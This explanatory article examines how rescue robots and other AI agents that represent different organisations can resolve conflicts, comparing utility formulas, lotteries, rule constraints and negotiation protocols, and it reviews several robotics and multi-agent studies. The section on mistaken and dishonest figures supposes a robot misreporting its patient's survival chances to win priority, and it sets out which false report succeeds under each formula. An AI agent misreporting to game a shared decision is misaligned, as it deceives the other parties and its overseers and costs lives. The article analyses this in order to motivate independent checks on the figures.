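- Expected total: T(x) = EU₁(x) + … + EUₙ(x). A gain counts the same whoever receives it.
- Maximin: M(x) = min{EU₁(x), …, EUₙ(x)}. Only the worst-off person's number counts.
- Product: N(x) = EU₁(x) × … × EUₙ(x). A gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone who has little.

Ranking options by total utility makes sense only if one point of utility means the same for everybody. Ranking them by the product of the utilities doesn't require a common scale, because if one organisation multiplied all its figures by ten, every option's product would grow by the same factor and the order would stay the same. This helps when the agents come from organisations that use different scales, although the parties still have to agree on what counts as zero.

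### The corridor in numbers

| Order | Expected total | Maximin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3³ = 0.0243 |
| B goes first | 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.0432 |
| Choice | B first | A first | B first |

The sum of the four people's survival chances is the expected number of survivors. Sending A first raises the patient's chance by 0.7, while sending B first raises three people's chances by 0.3 each, or 0.9 in total. B therefore goes first, because that order gives 0.2 more expected survivors. Multiplying the chances instead of adding them gives the same order. If the four survival outcomes were independent, the product would also be the probability that everyone survives, which is low either way.

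Maximin gives the opposite order, because the worst-off person has a chance of 0.3 if A goes first and 0.2 if B does. It ignores how many people are at each level, so it would still send A first if there were a hundred people at the end of the corridor instead of three, even though about 29 fewer people would be expected to survive. Few fire services would accept that, but maximizing the total is as hard to defend. It would let the patient's chance fall to zero whenever enough other people gained a little.

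The calculation settles the case once somebody has chosen a formula. However, the hospital and the fire service can each work out which formula puts its own robot first, and each has a reason to prefer that one. They would probably agree more easily before any fire, when neither knows whose people will be the worst off or whose will be more numerous.

### Drawing lots

The robots could also choose at random. If A gets the corridor with probability p, the patient's chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.7p, and each of the other three has a chance of 0.6 − 0.3p. These chances are equal, at 0.48, when p is 0.4.

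This lottery is much better for the worst-off person than either fixed order, and it yields only 0.08 fewer expected survivors than sending B first. It is the best option if the robots apply maximin to people's chances before the draw. The product is highest under a slightly different lottery, in which A goes first with a probability of about 0.29, the patient has a 0.40 chance and the others have 0.51. No lottery has a higher total than sending B first, because a mixture of 1.8 and 2.0 cannot exceed 2.0.

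The chances are equal only until the draw. Once A has won, the patient's chance is 0.9 and the others' is 0.3, and someone who cares about the number of survivors will want to overrule the result. A lottery is useful only if each organisation will accept losing and neither robot can rig the draw.

### Mistaken and dishonest figures

All these results depend on estimates that a robot would have to make in a burning building. If the three people's chance when B goes first were below about 0.533 instead of 0.6, A first would have the higher total, because 0.2 + 3 × 0.533 is about 1.8, the total for A first. An error of 0.07 in that one estimate is enough to change the choice, since the calculation counts it three times. The same error doesn't affect maximin, but maximin would switch to B first if the patient's chance after waiting were above 0.3 instead of 0.2.

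Designers can have the robots check how much each estimate would have to change to alter their choice. If a small change would be enough, the check would at least show that the decision depends on a guess.

Dishonest reports all favour the sender, unlike honest mistakes, which can go either way. Only robot A can examine its patient. If it reports chances of 1.0 for going first and 0.0 for waiting, instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the total for A first becomes 1.9 and the total for B first becomes 1.8. Robot A therefore uses the corridor first, and the true expected number of survivors falls from 2.0 to 1.8. A triage program that is overcautious about its own patients could have the same effect without the hospital intending it. Vehicles that send each other estimates of harm face the same problem.

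Changing the formula changes which lie works:

- Under the product, robot A needs only one small lie. Reporting the patient's chance after waiting as 0.11 instead of 0.2 is enough to send A first.
- Under maximin, robot B can win by reporting that its three people have a 0.1 chance if they wait, instead of 0.3.
- Under the lottery that equalises chances, robot A should make its patient sound worse off in both cases. If it reports 0.3 for going first and 0.0 for waiting, the draw becomes a certainty in its favour. Under the total, the same report would lose it the corridor.

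None of these formulas protects the people whose robot reports accurate figures. The organisations would need an independent check on the figures, such as a sensor that neither of them controls or a record that investigators could examine afterwards.

### The robot that could not choose

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) reports one of the first tests of outcome prediction on physical robots. A small wheeled robot had a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anything moving nearby. For each action the robot could take, the engine simulated the next ten seconds and estimated the danger to everyone present.

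In one example of this method, a robot and a person are both approaching a hole, and danger is scored from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stops or turns left, it is safe (0) but the person falls in (10). If it goes straight, both fall in. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them but keeps the person out of the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here is turning right.

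In the experiments, other robots stood in for people and the hole existed only in software. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so it could test roughly 30 actions every half second. On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. When one proxy human moved toward the hole, the robot left its route and intercepted the proxy in every run.

The team then sent two proxy humans towards the hole at once, both the same distance from it. Winfield's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) reports that over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs, there was clearly time to save one.

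The failures occurred because the engine reran its calculation every half second without storing its previous choice. The two rescues were almost equally urgent, so a tiny change in position could change which one it chose. The robot would set off towards one proxy human, run the calculation again and turn towards the other, losing time with each turn until it could reach neither. But rerunning the calculation had also made the single rescues reliable, because the engine predicted that everyone would keep moving in a straight line and each new run corrected the error in that prediction.

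The successful runs depended a lot on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot had already set off when it detected the other. A coin toss could have had the same effect, provided the robot kept to the result.

None of the three formulas would have determined which proxy human to save. Suppose that a rescued proxy human has a utility of 1 and a lost one has 0. Saving either gives a total of 1, so the total leaves a tie. Maximin and the product do worse because they score every option 0, including saving neither, so a robot that used either formula alone might not act at all. Theorists repair maximin with a principle called leximin, which compares the second-worst-off person when the worst-off tie. Under leximin, the robot would save one of the two, but the choice between them would still be a tie.

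Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing which of the two to save, because they thought the choice was a matter for ethics, not engineering. This is reasonable, but the lack of a rule still affected the outcome. The robot saved neither in 42% of runs, which is worse than saving either one.

Later versions changed the implementation more than the ethics. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) used humanoid robots that recalculated about once a second and compared at most five destinations. The system imposed the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This margin, which engineers call hysteresis, stops small fluctuations from changing the decision.

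It did not solve the problem. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports five trials of the humanoid version with two proxy humans in danger. In three of them the robot started towards one and then switched to the other, which he calls "pathologically indecisive". This is possibly because the safety score rose steeply, from 0.08 at the dangerous spot to 0.92 half a metre away, so a slight change in a predicted position could change which rescue scored higher. A robot that committed to one rescue would avoid this, but it might persist after that rescue had become hopeless.

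In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added an intervention-planning module, explicit logical rules for the final choice, and a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box. They also verified the decision module by model checking, which shows that the robot acts for the right reasons given its beliefs but cannot show that those beliefs are true. The rules came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and the team acknowledges that these give no way to choose between two people when a robot can save only one. Winfield wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (July 2025) that nobody was yet using ethical robots in the real world.

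### When each agent maximises for itself

In those experiments only one robot predicted what the others would do. Winfield (2018) also had two robots with consequence engines approach each other head-on. Each predicted that the other would keep going straight. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, both acted on this prediction at the same moment, which made it wrong. They turned into each other's path and had to dodge again.

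Agents that each maximise only their own utility can do badly even when they predict correctly. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Bharadwaj and colleagues use, each agent receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. An agent receives more by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two agents that reason this way end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

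Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a related failure among language models. Four copies of the same model each managed the electricity of one member of an energy community, with instructions to keep that member supplied. They could draw on a shared reserve that renewed itself but could not communicate. When demand was no higher than the reserve's peak rate of renewal, the groups preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% above that rate, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between the fifth and seventh rounds. The agents later had to rely more on fallback energy, and the reserve lost capacity. This happened with models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families.

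The team calculated that the reserve would survive if each member maximised only its own service but gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone does not explain the result. The real agents behaved like optimisers that gave later rounds too little weight. A designer therefore has to decide how far ahead an agent should predict as well as whose outcomes it should count.

In *Computational Transcendence*, Deshmukh and Srinivasa (2022) let an agent count other agents' outcomes along with its own. In a two-agent case, the agent multiplies the other's payoff by a weight g between 0 and 1, adds the result to its own payoff, and divides the sum by 1 + g. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 6 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect.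 When g is 0, it expects 3 from cooperating and 5.5 from defecting. When g is 1, it expects 5.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected value when g is above one third.

Such an agent is easy to exploit. With g at 1, an agent that cooperates with a defector has a utility of 5, although its own payoff is 0. If it were acting for a patient, its utility would still be 5 even though the patient got nothing.

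### Agents with different ethics on one network

Chhabra, Sama and colleagues, in *Evaluating Computational Models of Ethics for Autonomous Decision Making*, compared that approach with three others on a simulated network where agents send messages through intermediaries. Forwarding a message burdens an intermediary and brings it no benefit, while the sender benefits only if the message gets through. Every intermediary therefore has a selfish reason to drop messages, but if all of them did, the network would be useless. An agent whose total burden passes a set threshold burns out and has to stop forwarding for a while.

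In the main comparison, 400 agents in four equal groups shared a network, and the team averaged the results of 1,000 simulations.

| Type of agent | How it decides whether to forward a message | Result in the mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Compares the sender's benefit with the cost of forwarding | Forwards the most, receives the least utility |
| Deontic (duty-based) | Learns from how often other agents forward its own messages | Forwards the smallest share, seldom burns out |
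| Virtue | Earns points for reliability, up to a limit, and weighs them against its costs | Burns out the most |
| Transcended | Counts part of the sender's payoff as its own | High utility, fewest burnouts, forwards readily |

The agents that tried to maximise everyone's utility did worst for themselves. This matters in practice to any organisation considering deploying such an agent among others with different aims. If the hospital's robots minimised total harm while everyone else's robots served their own users, the hospital's patients could wait more often than anybody else's.

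Some of the result, however, comes from how the agents were programmed. The virtue and transcended agents take their accumulated costs into account, but the utilitarian agent considers only the current message, so it cannot foresee that it will burn out and stop helping anyone. A utilitarian agent that predicted further ahead might drop a few messages to stay in service. The deontic agent is also an odd representative of duty, because it adjusts to its neighbours' conduct. In separate trials with adversaries that forwarded only 5% of messages, its behaviour deteriorated the most of any type. Because the experiment tests four particular programs, it is not a reliable comparison of the four moral theories.

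### Choosing what everyone should choose

The economist John Roemer proposed another way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he called Kantian equilibrium after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Each agent asks which action it would like all the agents to take. The idea is simplest in a symmetric game, where the agents have the same options and swapping their actions only swaps their payoffs. Let r(a, …, a) be what each agent receives if all of them choose a. An action a\* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every available action a,

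r(a\*, …, a\*) ≥ r(a, …, a)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent compares the payoff of 3 if both agents cooperate with the payoff of 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. It does not consider the payoff of 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, because that outcome requires the two agents to act differently.

Bharadwaj and colleagues designed Kant-Q, an algorithm that learns Kantian equilibria by trial and error. After each round, an agent observes its own reward and whether everyone chose the same action. It updates its estimates of the actions' values only if they did. The team proved that, in symmetric games where the agents keep trying every action together, their estimates converge to the same values, and the highest-valued action is a Kantian equilibrium.

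They tested it on the simulated lake, which holds up to 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month the agents ask for a catch, and the remaining stock then doubles up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, it is full again the next month. Kant-Q agents learned to do this with both 5 and 200 agents, and each caught 120 tons over a year. Agents that learned separately to maximise their own catch asked for 45 tons or more on average from a full lake, so they emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons each.

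A third group learned from the average reward of the whole team, which amounts to maximising the total. At its best setting with five agents, the group kept fish in the lake and caught 113 tons per agent on average, but some agents caught much more than others because the reward gave them no reason to share equally. With 200 agents and the same setting, the lake had no fish left after a month.

Kant-Q's success depended on the agents agreeing beforehand on a common source of random numbers, so that they all tried the same action at the same time. When they explored independently, their actions seldom matched, they learned little, and the lake failed even with five agents. A Kant-Q agent also cannot detect or punish an agent that always defects. The method therefore suits copies run by one owner better than agents that are unfamiliar with each other.

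*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that language models can apply similar reasoning without this training. Samoylenko prompted models that were sharing limited computing resources to consider what would happen if others followed the same rule. The results depended on how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective than stronger ones.

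The method fails in the corridor, which is not a symmetric game. If both robots must take the same action, they can either enter, which blocks the corridor, or wait, which leaves it empty. For unequal agents, Roemer has each one ask whether it would want everybody to change their behaviour by the same amount or by the same factor. That makes sense for fishing boats, although the two versions can differ. A boat that usually catches less than ten tons loses more if every catch is cut by five tons than if every catch is halved. But a robot cannot change its order of entry by 10%, so the question makes no sense in the corridor.

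The robots would have to compare policies, such as "worst hurt first" and "larger group first", instead of actions. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this extension as the main open direction. It would prevent deadlock if both robots arrived at the same policy. But they might not, because the hospital and the fire service could sincerely disagree about which of these policies every rescue robot should follow.

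## Rules as limits on what an agent may maximise

The hospital might accept that robot A should maximise the expected number of survivors, but want to limit this with a rule that protects its patient, such as never keeping a patient waiting. Designers can combine a rule with a utility in two ways. The rule can remove options, so that the agent chooses the best of those that remain, or the agent can subtract a penalty from the utility for each violation.

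### Removing an option or putting a price on it

Let U(x) be the utility of option x, and let vₙ(x) be 1 if x breaks rule n and 0 if it does not. The two designs are then:

- Constraint: choose the x with the highest U(x) among the options for which every vₙ(x) is 0.
- Penalty: choose the x with the highest U(x) − Σₙ wₙ · vₙ(x), where wₙ is the cost of breaking rule n.

In the corridor, let U be the expected number of survivors, which is 1.8 if A goes first and 2.0 if B does. Suppose the hospital's rule is the only one. As a constraint, the rule removes the option "B first", so A goes first. As a penalty subtracted from U, it has the same effect only if the penalty is greater than 0.2. With ten people trapped instead of three, U would be 3.9 if A went first and 6.2 if B did. The constraint would still send A first, but the penalty would have to be greater than 2.3 to do so. A constraint therefore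 protects the patient however many other people are lost as a result, while a penalty does so only up to a limit that somebody has to set in advance.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers of learning systems should use constraints rather than penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is that penalties are hard to set. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a penalty that roughly achieved this took seven training runs. Penalties are also easier to weaken unnoticed, because lowering one can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a limit visibly changes the requirement.

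In some problems, no penalty gives the right answer. Suppose a program has to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best permitted value is x = π/6. If the program instead minimises cos x + c · sin x, the minimum is always at one end of the range. When c is below 1, the program picks π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, it picks 0, which is far stricter than necessary. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences, but the hospital and the fire service might disagree about whether the hospital's rule is a preference or a requirement.

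A limit can also apply to an average or to every occasion. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in a survival game with rules such as not killing harmless animals. They compared agents with similar average scores and looked at the worst tenth of each agent's games. In those games, agents trained with fixed penalties averaged 2.20 violations, agents limited to an average of one violation per game averaged 1.14, and agents that lost credit for any game with more than one violation averaged 1.04. The methods looked the same when the team compared only average scores and average violations. A robot's good conduct in other fires doesn't help a patient it abandons in one, so the hospital would want the limit to apply every time.

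Removing options works better for prohibitions than for duties to act. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a delivery robot that meets people on a narrow bridge and sometimes finds someone drowning below. A filter can block a move that would push a person off the bridge. Rescuing someone takes a series of moves, so the robot has to learn it as a task. If the robot could reach the drowning person only by pushing somebody else off, it would have to rank the two duties, and it learns that ranking from human feedback.

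### When every option breaks a rule

Adding punishments to an agent's score can produce the same behaviour as ranking compliance above the score, if the agent is always able to comply. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained an agent to play a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earned points but broke the rules. Both methods led to the same best strategy, whatever the size of the punishment. Pac-Man can always leave the ghosts alone, so the result may not hold for agents that sometimes cannot comply.

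If the fire service adds its own rule, that the larger group must never wait, each order breaks one rule and the constraint removes both. Robots with no further instructions would then stand still, which is worse for everybody. The penalty design still gives an answer. If the penalty is h for breaking the hospital's rule and f for breaking the fire service's, putting A first scores 1.8 − f and putting B first scores 2.0 − h. A therefore goes first if h is more than 0.2 above f. Only the difference between the penalties matters, so each organisation could secure its preferred order by raising the penalty for breaking its own rule.

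Neufeld describes a compromise in which a supervisor program normally removes every action that breaks a rule. If no action is left, a "lesser evil" module scores the actions by how much they violate the rules, and the agent chooses among those with the lowest score. The table compares the three designs in the corridor.

| Design | Hospital's rule only | Both rules, equal weight | Both rules, hospital's weighted 0.1 higher |
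|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint alone | A first | No option left | No option left |
| Constraint with lesser-evil module | A first | B first, because utility breaks the tie | A first |
| Penalty | A first if the cost is above 0.2 | B first | B first |

The designs differ most in the last column. The lesser-evil module compares violations before it considers survivors, so a small difference in weight would send A first even if a hundred people were trapped. Under the penalty, the same difference is too small to outweigh 0.2 survivors.

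An agent may be able to avoid such situations by looking ahead. Alcaraz explains that Neufeld's learning agent separately estimates the reward and the rule violations it expects from each action. Among the actions whose expected violations stay below a maximum, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. A robot that learned to expect a deadlock in the corridor could choose another route, if there was one, before reaching it.

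Uncertainty about the facts can also make a rule conflict look worse than it is. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) describes a car that has to move right because an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, but there may be a cyclist on its right. The penalty is 1 for failing to move and 2 for moving into the cyclist's path. If the car cannot tell whether the cyclist is there, it assumes the worst and stays where it is, whether the chance of a cyclist is 1% or 99%. If there is no cyclist, it has blocked the emergency vehicle needlessly.

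Engesser and Ciabattoni then rewrite the rules to refer to what the car believes. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. These rules never conflict, so they need no weights. However, the rewriting works only because somebody has already decided that the cyclist's safety comes first.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested learning agents on 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless the agent diverts or stops it in a way that harms someone else. Each agent was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it followed a ranked list of norms. In the standard case, where pulling a lever kills one person instead of five, an agent that subtracted norm violations from its reward scored 0.935. Two agents designed to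 keep violations below a limit scored 0.890 and 0.024, while random actions scored 0.297.

The limit was zero, which no agent can meet if somebody is harmed whatever it does. This may help explain the score of 0.024, but the agent that scored 0.890 had the same limit, so the learning method must also matter.

### When safety outweighs a traffic rule

A driver can sometimes keep everyone safe by breaking a rule. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher designed a program that monitors a self-driving car and recommends what it should do. A plan scores 10 if it keeps other road users safe, 10 if it keeps the passengers safe and 9 if it respects the traffic rules. In one example, the car has a green light but a pedestrian is hurrying across the road. Braking scores 10 because it protects the pedestrian. Driving on scores 9 because it follows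 the rules, which in this design require the car to cross on green, so the program recommends braking.

The choice would be the same if following the rules scored 1 instead of 9. The program compares one score per plan and does not multiply it by a probability, so it breaks the rule to avoid any danger it recognises, however small. This scoring also causes trouble when two people are at risk, as in a second example where another car is close behind. Braking protects the pedestrian and driving on protects the passengers, so both plans score 10 and the program hands control to the human driver. It cannot take into account that hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than being hit from behind at low speed.

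Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the design. They planned to extend it to several cars at one junction, where the program's recommendations to different cars might conflict, but left open how to resolve such conflicts.

### Five agents in search and rescue

*Moral Rebel Agents* compares both designs in a simulation called Mini Search-and-Rescue. A rescue vehicle moves around a 20-by-20 grid that contains five victims, five 4-by-4 hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigns it one victim to rescue, but it may find others on the way. It can carry two people at a time, and victims it doesn't pick up within 45 time units can no longer be rescued. Entering a hazardous cell always breaks a rule. In one of the experiment's two versions, it also takes six time units instead of the usual one.

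The five kinds of agent use the same planner but differ in when they may change the plan:

- The amoral agent goes straight to the assigned victim and ignores hazards and other victims.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up victims within five cells if this increases its utility.
- The deontic agent goes only to the assigned victim, but replaces a step into a hazard with a safer step if there is one.
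- The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids hazards and picks up other victims if the rule allows it and this increases its utility.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It makes at most one such rescue per mission.

Utility is 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, minus 100 for each death and further points for time and exposure to hazards. The utilitarian agent therefore treats hazards as a penalty, while the last three agents treat them as a constraint.

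Suppose the user assigns the agent to rescue John, but Sheila is closer. The utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic agents both go to Sheila first, and John's deadline passes. The dutiful agent works out that it cannot save John if it does the same, so it leaves Sheila, picks up John and then has time to rescue Max.

The team ran each agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios in both versions.

| Agent | Rule violations when hazards cost time | Assigned victim rescued, hazards cost time | Assigned victim rescued, hazards cost no extra time |
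|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Some | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Most | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | None | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | None | Relatively low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | None | 0.812 | 0.811 |

The deontic agent rescued the assigned victim more often than the amoral agent, even though that rescue was the amoral agent's only goal. The rule improved results only because the forbidden route was also slow. The amoral agent took the shortest route without considering how long it would take. Crossing four hazardous cells takes 24 time units, more than half the deadline, while going round them usually adds only a few moves. When hazards added no extra time, the amoral agent rescued every assigned victim and the deontic agent did no better than before.

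The deontic agent's failures are more troubling. It lost the assigned victim in about 19% of scenarios, even when hazards caused no delay. Five randomly placed zones cover about 18% of the grid on average, so most of these victims were probably inside a hazard zone. If so, the agent complied perfectly with its rule by abandoning the people in the most dangerous places, and a fire service would probably want an exception to that rule.

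The dutiful agent also rescued the most people when hazards caused delays. Without those delays, it rescued 1.540 people per mission, compared with 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Part of its advantage may come from how the other agents calculate utility. They look ahead only to the moment when they pick up the extra victim, so they ignore the assigned victim's death if it happens later. One more person on board is worth 50 points, which easily outweighs a short detour. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead might behave much more like the dutiful one.

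Only one agent acts in this simulation. The victims make no decisions, and no second vehicle can fetch Sheila while the first fetches John. Designers of a team could reuse the dutiful agent's checks, and an agent that keeps its commitments would probably be easier for others to plan around. But the rescue rates are weak evidence of how a team would perform. With two vehicles, the value of going to Sheila depends on whether the other vehicle is already on its way to her, and both might go to her and leave John.

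In the corridor, the commitment check could bring back the deadlock that ranked principles caused if each robot treated waiting as a failure to carry out its own assignment.

### Agents that calculate each other's utilities

Some agents take others into account. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that research on systems with several learning agents often treats ethical behaviour as maximising the benefit to the group. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, instead let each agent pursue its own goals until those goals conflict with another agent's.

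An empathic agent calculates the utility of each joint action for itself and for every other agent on a shared scale. It also applies rules about which joint actions are acceptable to each agent. If the joint action with the highest utility for itself is acceptable to every agent, it does its part of that action. Otherwise, it looks for the acceptable joint action with the highest combined utility, which Kampik and colleagues calculate in their examples by multiplying the agents' utilities.

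In one example, vehicles A and B reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. A takes 20 time units to pass through and B takes 10. Every 10 units of waiting lowers a vehicle's utility by 0.1.

| Joint action | Utility for A | Utility for B | Product | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drives, B waits | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A waits, B drives | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
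| Both drive | −∞ | −∞ | None | No |

If both vehicles use the simplest version of the agent, they crash. A's favourite joint action is the one in the first row, and B's is the one in the second. Both are acceptable, so each vehicle does its part in its own favourite, which is to drive. The rules correctly forbid a crash, but each vehicle applies them to a joint action that the other will not carry out.

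Two improved versions avoid this. The "lazy" agent checks whether its first choice would still turn out well if the other agent reasoned in the same way. Here it would not, so both agents switch to the acceptable joint action with the highest product, and A waits. The "full" agent chooses the Nash equilibrium with the highest product. Both acceptable rows are equilibria, because a vehicle that changed its action alone would cause either a crash or a standstill. The second of these rows has the higher product, so A waits again.

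If two joint actions tie, the agents list them in a fixed alphanumeric order and take the first. This keeps them coordinated, but in the corridor, who lived could depend on the robots' names.

We can apply the method to the corridor by taking each robot's utility to be the expected number of survivors among its own people. If A goes first, the utilities are 0.9 for A and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 for B, with a product of 0.81. If B goes first, they are 0.2 and 1.8, with a product of 0.36. The empathic robots therefore send A first, although multiplying the four people's individual chances sent B first. Multiplying the robots' utilities gives the hospital's one patient as much weight as the fire service's three people together, so designers who want every person to count equally have to combine utilities across people rather than agents.

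The acceptability rules can also exclude every possible order, as would happen if the hospital declared "B first" unacceptable and the fire service declared "A first" unacceptable. The design assumes that this never happens.

Kampik and colleagues programmed their examples but did not test the agents in traffic. They assume that every agent can observe everything relevant and runs the same algorithm. In the bottleneck, A gives way because it expects B to drive and B expects A to wait. If B were an ordinary car whose driver also decided to wait, both would stand still. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that an empathic agent would need to be able to negotiate with other kinds of agents.

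## Negotiation between agents that represent different people

Agents can negotiate without running the same algorithm or being able to calculate each other's utilities, both of which Kampik's empathic agents needed in order to coordinate. In an alternating-offers protocol, one agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. Each agent judges offers by its own standard, so two agents can agree on who goes first without agreeing on why. Computer scientists have mostly used this protocol for bargaining over prices and resources, where each side tries to get as much as it can. An agent negotiating over an ethical question may also concede because its user would want it to.

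*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) implements this idea in working robots, using software that runs on top of a robot's ordinary controller. The software starts a negotiation only when two robots need something only one can use at a time, such as a lift or a narrow corridor. It follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics (laws and regulations) and soft ethics (people's own moral preferences). The robots always obey the law and negotiate only over the preferences.

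### Profiles, status and context

Each user fills in an ethical profile on a phone. The profile is a list of dispositions, which are statements such as "give precedence to elderly people", and the user gives each one a grade for how much it matters. The grades can differ from place to place. In the team's example, Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and her grades are:

| Whom to give precedence to | At the airport | At the hospital |
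|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured people | 3 | 4 |
| People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| People travelling with a pet | 2 | Does not apply |
| People with serious medical conditions | Does not apply | 3 |

Users also report their status, a list of conditions that are each true or false, such as being injured or elderly. The robot adds the context, such as the location, the flight time and the gate. Each true condition activates the matching disposition. The robot sends other robots only the true conditions, never the profile, and users can keep any of these conditions private.

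A user's grades apply to everyone, including the user. When Alice's robot compares two travellers, an injury counts for 3 whether it is Alice's or somebody else's. Because the robot uses only Alice's grades for both sides, nobody has to decide whether a 3 from Alice means the same as a 3 from Bob, as they would when adding up utilities across people.

### Making and judging an offer

An offer names the task in dispute, such as taking the lift, and discloses some of the user's conditions as reasons for going first. The first offer discloses one condition, and each later offer adds one more. To judge an offer, the receiving robot calculates its utility:

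U = G(conditions the sender has disclosed) − G(all of the receiver's own user's conditions)

Here G is the sum of the grades that the receiver's user gives to those conditions. The receiver then follows four rules in order:

1. If U is above 0, accept. The sender's user goes first.
2. Otherwise, reject the offer and make a counter-offer that discloses one more condition.
3. If there is nothing left to disclose, send an empty offer, so that the other robot can continue.
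4. If there is nothing left to disclose and the other robot has also sent an empty offer, quit without agreement.

The talks always end, because each user has a limited number of conditions.

In the lift example, two robots are taking Alice and Bob, who are both in wheelchairs, to their gates, and the lift holds only one wheelchair. Bob is elderly and his flight is boarding soon. His robot first discloses that he is elderly, which counts for 2 on Alice's grades. Alice's injury counts for 3 and her anxiety for 1, so the utility is 2 − 4 = −2. Her robot therefore rejects the offer and replies that she is injured.

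Bob's robot has been tracking his flight and has detected a gate change, so it rejects this and adds that he is in an emergency. Alice's grades now give Bob's two conditions a total of 2 + 5 = 7. The utility is 7 − 4 = 3, and her robot accepts. Bob takes the lift, while Alice waits or her robot looks for another lift nearby.

The robots reveal one condition at a time to avoid unnecessary disclosure, and Alice's robot never had to disclose her anxiety. This protection is lost if the negotiation fails, because a robot can quit only after both sides have made all their offers. By then, both users have disclosed every condition they were willing to share, without gaining anything.

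Adding up grades also produces odd rankings. At the airport, an elderly traveller with a pet counts for 4 on Alice's grades and an injured traveller counts for 3. Alice may never have meant a pet to put one traveller ahead of another with a broken leg. Several minor conditions can together outweigh a serious one, so the result depends on how finely the designers divide the list of conditions.

### The corridor, negotiated

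In the corridor case, suppose the hospital and the fire service each write a profile for their own robot. The hospital grades "badly hurt" at 5 and "several people trapped" at 3, and the fire service reverses these grades. Robot B offers the fact that three people are trapped. Robot A calculates 3 − 5 = −2 and rejects the offer. Robot A replies that its patient is badly hurt. Robot B also calculates −2 and rejects the offer. Neither robot has anything to add, so they quit.

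Now suppose robot B can also report that its three people are short of air, which the hospital grades at 3. Robot A then calculates 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 and gives way. Nobody's chance of survival has changed, but each condition is either true or false, so the result depends on whether somebody put "short of air" on the list.

Negotiation also does not settle who should write the profiles. Alice sets her own grades, but the patient in robot A may be unconscious, and the three people in the fire have never met robot B. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a research agenda by several of the same researchers, says that the fairness of a negotiation depends partly on who takes part, how they are represented and what they disclose. It lists the problem of affected people who cannot take part as unsolved.

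### What the robots did in the test

Memon and colleagues installed the software on two TurtleBot 4 robots, small wheeled machines for research. They invented ten personas, each with a profile and a status for an airport and for a hospital, using 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions. The robots negotiated four times for each of the 45 possible pairs of personas in each place, for a total of 180 runs per place.

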